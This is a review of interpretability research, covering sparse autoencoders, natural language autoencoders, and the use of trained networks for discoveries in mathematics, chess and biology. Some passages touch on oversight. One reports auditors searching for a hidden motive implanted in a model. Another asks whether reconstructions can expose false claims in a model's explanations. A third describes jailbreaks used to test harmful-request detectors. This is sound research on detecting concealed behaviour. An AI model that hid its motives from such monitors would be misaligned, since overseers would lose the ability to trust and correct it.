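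Removing a feature can have a small effect even if the feature is important, because later parts of the network can partly compensate for its loss. A large effect also doesn't prove that the feature performs the function in question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* compares this second problem with research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so the sudden disruption must partly reflect the effect on other regions.

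### One feature, many effects

When a feature fires may also tell us little about what it does to the output. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They call the pattern of these changes the feature's effect geometry. If v₁, v₂, … are the changes in n different contexts, each scaled to length 1, their agreement is the average over all pairs:

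C = average of vᵢ·vₖ for i ≠ k

If removing a feature lowers only the score of "France" in two contexts, the changes point the same way and C is 1. If removing another feature lowers only the score of "apple" in one context and only that of "car" in the other, the changes are at right angles and C is 0. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction within its layer, but the scores can change differently because later layers combine that change with the rest of the context.

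For the four tasks in the table, the three autoencoders gave 239 cases of a feature selected for a task. Removing the feature had a consistent one-directional effect in only three cases. The effects lay in a space of a few dimensions in three more and were diffuse in 74, while the remaining 159 cases fitted none of these categories. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, but not more often to a single direction. Of the 10,632 such features with enough data, 25 had effects in a consistent direction, and 14% to 36% had effects confined to a few dimensions, depending on the autoencoder.

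This is strong evidence that a feature doesn't always push the output the same way, at least in the one layer of one small model that the study covers. It is weaker evidence against the descriptions, because a feature that helps to copy a word *should* raise the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another. We could test that description better by checking the score of the word to be copied in each context than by looking for a fixed direction.

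Hoang and colleagues also review work that distinguishes features that track patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. Choosing features by when they fire can miss the second kind. In some studies, pushing activations along a chosen direction had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If we train a sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting weights, we might hope to get the same dictionary. To compare two dictionaries, we find the closest match in the second for each direction in the first, and average the cosines:

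agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ dᵢ·d′ⱼ

where the dᵢ and d′ⱼ are directions of length 1 from the two dictionaries. Identical dictionaries score 1, but random ones don't score 0. In 128 dimensions, the best match among a thousand or so random directions has a cosine of about 0.3.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026) tracked this score for a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Until then, agreement between runs was no better than chance, but afterwards it rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level. Stopping training at epoch 20 would have produced an accurate autoencoder with an almost arbitrary dictionary. In a larger language model, Pythia-410M, agreement eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for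 every dictionary size tested.

Agreement can be misleading. Resetting features that never fire, a common training trick, raised the agreement score to 0.888 by epoch 10, but the score later fell below the one reached without resetting. Liu attributes the early peak to the training procedure, not to structure in the activations.

Two runs can find the same subspace even when their individual features agree poorly. For example, one dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each direction's best match has a cosine of only 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that individual features can vary between runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. In such cases, it is safer to describe the subspace than any one direction in it.

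Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two other criteria for a dictionary. Fidelity is the R² of its reconstructions. Stability, despite the name, does not measure agreement between runs. It measures whether the features are distinct enough for each activation to have only one sparse decomposition. If every activation combines at most K features, and μ is the greatest similarity between any two features, the decomposition is unique when

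μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

With K = 3, the similarity between any two features must be below 0.2. With K = 50, the limit is about 0.01. Few dictionaries fully meet this condition, so the stability score is the largest quantile of μ and K at which the condition still holds.

Individual units reconstruct activations perfectly but have low stability. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, a published set of sparse autoencoders had 76% fidelity and 67% stability. A new version, in which a feature fires only above a learned positive threshold or below a negative one, reached 97% fidelity and nearly 100% stability. The comparison is not quite even, because the published autoencoders had been trained on more general text. An autoencoder that always used 50 features had a stability of only 39%, but it was also subject to the strict limit of 0.01. Hu and colleagues found that more stable features tended to have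 clearer meanings. Even so, a dictionary could score 100% on both criteria while the descriptions of its features were wrong.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector a in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces a vector â. Training reduces the average of

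‖a − â‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This formula does not require the verbalizer to write readable English, and when the researchers started from unmodified copies, it wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which had been prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer's style close to those summaries. The reconstructed activations had an R² of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

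Besides measuring reconstruction, the researchers tested the method by editing a description and observing the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They used the reconstructor to convert both versions to vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

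In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also reports a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive. Automated auditors without access to the model's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

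The explanations also contain many false statements, such as quotations that do not occur in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more often true. They recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Does a good reconstruction confirm the explanation?

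The announcement defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that this tests only whether the text identifies the activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine an explanation that first lists the apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, we could delete the second part, or replace it with a false account of the model's purpose, without making the reconstruction less accurate.

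The strongest evidence for this comes from an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder that started from deliberately false summaries reached an R² of 0.68 after full training, compared with 0.70 for one that started from honest summaries. Yet a language model that judged the explanations found only 0.7% of the claims from the first autoencoder plausible. For the second, the figure was still only 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

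The false summaries may have helped reconstruction partly because they usually still quoted the last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, reached an R² of 0.67. The false claims may also have been informative because their errors were related to the topic. Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Reconstruction therefore rewards informative text, whether or not it is true. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, even though its R² was lower, at 0.61.

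Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to test separately whether it could identify the right explanation of an activation and whether it could detect a false claim in that explanation. The right explanation matched the activation better than explanations of other activations did in all 320 comparisons. When compared with a copy edited to include one false claim, it matched better only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test treats the original explanation as true, although it may contain errors. Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it.

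Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This is some evidence that reconstruction favours truth, though the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims also did more harm when those claims were related to the text. We would expect both results if reconstruction depends on how close claims are to the topic and true claims are the closest on average. All the claims in that analysis were about the text, so it does not show whether claims about the model's reasoning are true.

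Supporters can better answer another objection, that the verbalizer merely guesses the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three of these models were given the same text, the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered models and recovered the secret word in most cases. The explanations must therefore contain information from the activations. But these tests look for a word that the activation contains, so they do not address whether an explanation correctly describes what the activation does.

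Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to testing that. Mossing was one of the original researchers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a language model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake, then tested whether the explanations revealed this. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help here. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

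Two other scores, for recognising the period of a text and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, fell with longer training while reconstruction kept improving. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the explanations more accurate. Using this reward throughout training made them vague.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the reconstructor but doesn't rely on its score. We edit the claim about what the activation does and reconstruct both versions. If the two vectors are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, we add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. The rabbit experiment did this for a planned word. The check is much harder for a claim such as "the model believes this is a test", because a state that tracked only the prompt's artificial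 style could respond to many of the same interventions.

### Are features the right unit?

All these tests start with something to describe, usually a direction. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a single meaning that a person could understand on its own. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. There is much more evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent *many* properties as directions.

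One objection to the strong version is that some directions may only make sense as part of a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times relies on a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a network had a similar feature, every description based on the inputs that activate it would fail, even though the feature would be real and important.

A larger set of features may also be a worse explanation. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A sparse autoencoder with a big enough dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each image would then activate one feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty could favour the nine features. Their descriptions would perfectly predict when they fire, but would hide how the network combines colour and shape.

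Some knowledge may not have a feature. A chess program can move its knights correctly without storing the rule for knights, if many small computations together produce only legal moves. We could describe how such a program behaves and how its parts interact, but we would find no feature that represents the rule.

Features can still be useful despite these objections. The Texas feature passed a demanding test, and a method can find many such features without finding everything. But because of the objections, when a description fails a test, the description may be wrong, or the direction may be the wrong thing to describe.

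*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, published in November 2026, therefore treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis in its own right. It proposes a set of principles, which amount to these questions:

| Question | Why the answer is not obvious |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the method of measurement? | Interventions can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input |
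| Is this the right unit to study? | Information can remain in a population of brain cells after researchers exclude every cell that responds selectively to it |
| Does the network use the information? | A probe can read properties that the task does not require |
| What does the component do? | Removing it also disturbs other components |
| How do the components work together? | The same individual roles can fit several arrangements |
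| What stays the same in other networks or training runs? | Individual features can change while a subspace or an algorithm persists |

An experiment on mice illustrates how to test the way components work together. Before a planned movement, matching regions in both halves of the brain are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. It took both results to show that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

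The principles help identify what a study has left open. For example, Hoang and colleagues showed that a model uses certain features for copying, but not how those features work together. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, so researchers can still disagree about, for example, how far an effect must exceed that of a random control. They also apply only to claims about the network, so claims about the outside world need separate evidence.

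## What have learned features revealed about the world?

People can also use a trained network to study whatever its data describe. If the network predicts something that nobody knew how to predict, its inputs must contain a pattern. Its accuracy is only a sign that this pattern exists, but examining the network may help people work out what it is. A proof, an experiment or new data can then confirm what they find.

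### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots are the same if we can deform one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which are quantities that such deformations don't change. Some invariants, such as the volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Mathematicians knew of few connections between the two kinds.

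In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, so there had to be some connection. To find it, they measured how strongly the network's loss L depended on each input xᵢ, averaged over many knots:

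rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Three inputs stood out. They were a real number λ and the two parts of a complex number μ, which describe two loops on a tube around the knot, one running along it and one around it. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature. For example, if λ is 16 and μ is 1 + i, then λ/μ = 8 − 8i. The slope is the real part, 8, so the signature should be near 4.

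The researchers first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature σ was at most a constant times the volume, plus another constant. This held in several large collections of knots, but they then constructed knots that violated it. What they finally proved was

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c. The injectivity radius measures how narrow the surrounding space is at its tightest point. The false conjecture had passed every test on existing data, so the proof was more than a formality.

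The network played a small part in this. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. The researchers also examined how the network's output depended on its inputs, not what its hidden layers represented. Still, the useful information was which three inputs mattered, since the 78% accuracy gave no information about slopes.

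### The murmurations of elliptic curves

Another discovery came from asking what separated two classes of elliptic curves that a simple classifier could already tell apart. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Number theorists want to know which solutions have fractions for both x and y. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite leftover set. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many such solutions, while a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. No known algorithm computes the rank of every curve.

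It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, where only remainders after division by p matter. The count usually includes one extra "point at infinity", and number theorists record how far it falls short of p + 1:

a_p = p + 1 − (number of solutions modulo p)

For the curve above and p = 5, we can try every x and y from 0 to 4. Eight pairs satisfy the equation, so with the extra point the count is 9, and a₅ = 5 + 1 − 9 = −3.

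*Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict each curve's rank from its a_p values for the first 1,000 primes. The classifier distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96.1% accuracy. After an earlier version of this result, experts had pointed out that a known quantity, the root number, distinguishes even ranks from odd ones, so the classifier might have been detecting only that. But the classifier also separated rank 0 from rank 2, which are both even, with 99.6% accuracy.

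*Mathematical Data Science* (2025) calls the prediction of an elliptic curve's rank from its coefficients a_p, one for each prime p, a satisfying demonstration of machine learning, but notes that one could also ask whether the a_p had structure of their own that determined the rank. Yang-Hui He and colleagues computed the principal components of the data without using the ranks, and the first component still separated the curves by rank. A curve's position along this component is a weighted sum of its a_p, so the researchers plotted the weights. When they restricted the data to curves of similar conductor, a measure of a curve's arithmetic complexity, the weights followed a smooth wave that died away as the primes grew.

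This suggested a plot that needs no machine learning. For each prime, He and colleagues averaged a_p over all curves with the same rank and a conductor in a given range. The averages rose and fell in waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 mirrored each other. They named the pattern after the murmurations of starlings. The pattern does not show in single curves, because a curve's a_p are unlikely to stay near the average. It is clearest among curves of similar conductor.

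Mathematicians could then study the averages directly. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) reports that Nina Zubrilina proved that similar averages converge for modular forms of weight 2, a family of which elliptic curves form only a thin subset, and that Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland have given a conjecture for elliptic curves themselves. The pattern in the computed averages is certain, but the general law for elliptic curves has not yet been proved.

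The classifier here had no hidden layers. Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, looked for the same pattern in a deeper network with about 1.3 million weights. They measured the saliency of each prime, which is how fast the score for the predicted rank changes with a_p. Early in training, the saliencies formed waves like the murmurations. Later they declined steadily, like the weights in Mestre–Nagao sums, an older method of estimating rank:

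(1/log b) × Σ (log p / p) a_p, over all primes p up to b

The network received each a_p divided by 2√p, and on that scale the weights are proportional to log p / √p. That ratio is 0.74 for p = 7 and 0.10 for p = 7,919.

The waves also depended on how large the primes were relative to the conductors. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on primes up to 10,000 and networks trained on primes up to the top of each conductor range.

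| Conductors | Accuracy, primes up to 10,000 | Accuracy, primes up to the largest conductor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 99.81% | (the same network) |
| 100,000 to 110,000 | 99.27% | 98.54% |
| 200,000 to 210,000 | 98.74% | 97.53% |
| 300,000 to 310,000 | 98.34% | 96.63% |

With primes up to 10,000, the waves appeared only for the smallest conductors. They appeared in every range with the larger primes, although those networks were less accurate. Someone who examined only the most accurate networks, and only after training, would mostly have rediscovered the older formula.

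The late saliencies are weaker evidence than the early ones. A saliency approximates the network's score as a weighted sum of its inputs. In the first three passes through the data, this approximation was close, with a median error of at most 2.4% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Over all of training, the median error ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0 times the change in score that the sum was supposed to explain.

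### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In both mathematical cases people ended up with a formula, but a chess concept may be useful even if nobody can write it down. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people did not have.

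When AlphaZero analyses a position, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers represented each concept as a direction that separates the network's activations along the line it selected from those along lines it rejected. To find this direction, they looked for a vector with few nonzero entries that scored the selected line higher at each step. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. The resulting direction may correspond to a plan, not just to something visible on the board.

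Many such directions are useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet apply the concept, on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the earlier version then chose the same moves as the later version more often in other positions illustrating the concept. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether its vector was easier to build from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games.

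Four top grandmasters then took part in a study. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles without any verbal explanation, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Each player solved only a dozen or so puzzles per phase, so the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle. All four went through the same phases, so we can't compare them with players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the players' choices moved closer to AlphaZero's. The argument that this made them better players depends on AlphaZero's strength at chess.

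### Known and missing labels in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in such chains. In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of one of these models, ESM-2. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched labels in protein databases, covering up to 143 concepts. The model's individual units had at most 46 clear matches per layer, covering up to 15 concepts. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite the work as a success and mention binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and structural motifs.

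These are necessarily rediscoveries, because the researchers recognised each feature by comparing it with what biologists had already recorded. But they show that a model trained only on sequences learned to represent things that people had established by experiment.

Features in a protein model can also point to gaps in databases. One feature fired on a short pattern called the Nudix box, including in a protein whose database entry did not list it. A different database did list it, which supported the feature but meant that the finding was new only to the first database. Other features fired consistently on groups of proteins without matching any label. These may represent something new, but they would need to be tested.

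### Single-cell models and the genes that vary together

Models of gene activity have been less successful. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on the activity of thousands of genes in about 30 million individual cells. Researchers hoped the models would reveal which genes control which others. A common approach is to treat strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

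Genes can vary together without controlling each other. Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. B and C will then be active in the same cells, so a model can use one to predict the other, but silencing B would leave C unchanged.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used experiments that silenced one gene at a time to test whether Geneformer's attention scores could identify the other genes whose activity changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed has a higher score than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

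| What the prediction used | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Ordinary correlation between genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple statistics for each gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to those statistics | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The third row uses a gene's variability, which is the same number whichever gene the experimenters silenced, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It predicts well because some genes change easily after almost any disturbance. Attention did predict better than correlation in the retinal cells, but it still added almost nothing to the simple statistics.

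Removing parts of the network gave a similar result. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched a database of known regulatory links. Switching off the top 50 lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, a drop that was not statistically significant, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697.

Attention did contain some biological structure. Early layers tended to link proteins that interact physically, and late layers linked regulators to their targets. It is unclear how much of this structure merely reflects the genes' general activity. In the leukaemia cells, correcting for that activity removed about 76% of the match with known regulatory links, but in another analysis in the same paper, 97% remained. The study also had no positive control, in which the same procedure recovers an already known regulatory network. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the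 test itself might be at fault.

Attention is only one part of a transformer, so Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, also looked for features in the activations. Sparse autoencoders for Geneformer's 18 layers produced 82,525 features, about half of which matched at least one entry in five biological databases. One early feature responded most to genes that control cell division. In a test of 50 features from layer 11, removing a feature affected the model's output for genes that fitted the feature's label more than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.4.

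The features did much worse on regulation. The study compared feature activations in normal cells with those in cells where experimenters had silenced one of 100 genes. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. But 48 of the 100 genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only three of those 48.

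An autoencoder trained on cells from more tissues raised this number from three to five, but none of the original three was among them. This suggests that many of the matches were due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoder or its training data, but the experiment rules out only one alternative, a lack of variety in the training cells. The database of known targets is incomplete, and on average fewer than three features changed per silenced gene, so the test could easily have missed some regulatory knowledge. The test does show that half of a model's features can match textbook biology even when the model is of little help in working out how genes regulate each other.

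Cancer models carry a similar risk. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) considers models that predict properties of a tumour, such as a mutation, from images of tissue. Suppose 60% of patients with one type of cancer have the mutation, and 5% of patients with another type do. If the two groups were the same size, a model that recognised only the type of cancer could predict the mutation with 77.5% accuracy, but it would give the same answer for every patient with the same cancer.

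DECAT checks whether a prediction stays stable when the mix of patients changes, and whether an independent measurement such as gene activity supports it. On data from 8,979 patients, it detected confounding by cancer type that AUROC did not reveal, without using labels for that confounder. In simulations with one standard way of matching images to gene activity, adding data increased false reports of shared biology from almost none with 50 samples to 22% with 1,000, because the larger samples made it easier to detect a signal but not to identify its source.

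### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues conclude from this mixed record that interpretability research is about the model, not the world. They start from the distinction between prediction and explanation in the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or its height from the shadow. Both predictions are equally good, but only the first also explains its result. Ordinary training rewards prediction, so it does not favour the explanatory direction. If a model has not learned the mechanism, no analysis of its activations can recover it. As evidence, they cite the single-cell results and the orbit experiments, in which a transformer predicted the motion of planets accurately but failed to apply Newton's law.

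They conclude that people should build explanatory structure into the training itself. Their proposal, the mechanistic world model, has three parts: variables that describe a system, a library of mechanisms that say how variables change, and a structure that specifies which mechanism acts on which variables. A rule for springs, for example, could apply to both a mattress and a car's suspension, with different variables filling the same roles. Training would minimise

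loss = Ω_p + Ω_c + Σ (prediction error in each system)

where Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and Ω_c encourages the model to reuse mechanisms across systems. No existing model has all of this. The closest, COMET, learns a library of reusable modules, but it handles only interactions between pairs of objects and does not yet scale. Posner and colleagues also concede that larger predictive models might develop such structure without special training.

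The argument's premise is much stronger than its conclusion. We can't learn from Geneformer's activations whether one gene regulates another, however well we interpret them, but we couldn't learn it from a mechanistic world model alone either. A short, reusable mechanism can still be the wrong one, so we would have to test it on the world. A circular orbit, for example, fits two equally simple laws of force. The evidence that ordinary training fails is also not clear enough to support the argument, since other researchers dispute what the orbit transformer had learned before its fine-tuning.

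*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* accepts the premise but concludes that a mechanism found in a model is first of all a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model may compute its answers in a way unrelated to how the data arose. But if we know the mechanism precisely, we can derive specific predictions from it and test them with new data or experiments, where possible without the model. HypotheSAEs does this with written descriptions of features, which researchers then check on new texts.

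The mathematical discoveries fit this account well. Nobody trained the knot network or the rank classifier to represent explanations, and the mathematicians did not need to trust either model. They used a clue from each to choose a quantity to study, and they could examine that quantity directly.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish interpretability, the ability to understand a model's structure, from explainability, the ability to connect that structure with scientific knowledge. In their view, a discovery needs both. By this standard, the wave in the principal component weights was interpretable from the start, but it became a discovery only when people connected it to the average behaviour of curves.

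How useful the hypotheses are depends on how hard they are to test. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues could average a_p over existing tables of elliptic curves as soon as they thought of it. About 39,000 of the features found by Geneformer's autoencoders have no label, and each could be unknown biology or noise. Nearly all of them fire together with labelled features, but Kendiukhov notes that this may be almost unavoidable, because nearly all the features in each layer fall into just six to twelve groups that fire together. Testing every unlabelled feature in living cells would be a huge undertaking. A model trained to use fewer, reusable mechanisms could help, even if its mechanisms were no more certain to be true, because it would give biologists a shorter list to test.

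## When do outputs tell more than features?

The simplest argument for judging networks by their outputs is that people use the outputs. A correct translation serves the person using a translation program however the network produced it, and well-organised features inside the network don't make a wrong translation any more useful to them.

Output scores also have practical advantages. Given labelled examples, a computer can calculate accuracy quickly. Researchers can use the same score to compare any two systems, including those whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. Features are harder to compare because the units of two networks don't correspond, and even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different sets of features. People also usually find it easier to agree on whether a photograph shows a horse than on what a feature means.

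Some interpretability researchers judge their own tools by how well those tools perform a task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against. They therefore compared autoencoders with simpler methods on a task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability.

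It is hard to dispute that a feature doesn't matter if it never affects an output, but a tester sees only a sample of outputs. A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true error rate of 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would make about 3,000 mistakes in a million conversations. A feature with no effect on familiar inputs may also affect the output on unfamiliar ones.

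### Better tests without opening the network

The easiest improvement is to report accuracy separately for each group of examples. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of ordinary images and 50% of a rare kind that makes up 2% of the test set. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 97%, which hides the failures on the rare kind. Separate scores reveal them only if someone has thought of the group and labelled its members. Testing every group is impractical because ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 groups, so a test set of 1,000 images would have less than one image per group on average. Even with 20 images in a group, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

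Testing a network on data from a new source can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. If a classifier relies on a hospital's printed label, its accuracy will probably fall on scans from a hospital that doesn't use one, even if the tester never noticed the label and only suspected that the source might matter. The test misses any shortcut that both sources share. A fall in accuracy also doesn't identify the cause, since the new hospital may have blurrier scans or sicker patients.

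Altering inputs can help show which properties a system uses. Smith and colleagues did this when they tested detectors of harmful requests to a chatbot. They added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a chatbot into complying) to harmful requests, and placed harmful text inside harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. A detector that responded only to violent words would wrongly flag the word-counting requests. However, the tester must already suspect a particular property, and the edit can make the input unlike anything the system will receive in practice. If the edit adds an object to a picture, adding an irrelevant object of the same size is a useful control.

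Networks with the same accuracy may differ in how easily they learn a new task. A tester can fine-tune each one on a few examples of that task and compare the results. If one network needs 50 examples and another needs 5,000, the first probably started with more of the relevant structure. The inductive bias probe works this way, but the tester has to propose the underlying states in advance, and fine-tuning may itself erase some of the structure.

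Output tests depend heavily on what people think to test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations of language models can detect only what their designers set out to measure.

### Detecting concepts that people can already name

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to detect a given concept in a network's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They selected the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with other methods, including ordinary logistic regression, that used the raw activations of the same model, Gemma 2 9B.

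Someone with a new task doesn't know which method will do best. To imitate this, the researchers chose a method for each task using validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average result, and the probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. The autoencoders also gave no overall advantage with small training sets, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

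One apparent success of autoencoder probes depended on a weak comparison. Autoencoder probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text outperformed last-token probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the other probes could also combine information from several tokens.

Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on altered data too. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Testing on new data showed that the description was too broad.

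Smith and colleagues got a similar result with harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on data from new sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Probes that used a few autoencoder features could do almost as well on familiar data but were noticeably worse on the new data. The researchers then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. The AUROC of these probes was lower than that of probes on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on the new data, so the reconstructions had left out relevant information.

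These results are evidence against autoencoders, but not against looking inside the network, since the linear probes that beat them also read its activations.

### AxBench and the reply

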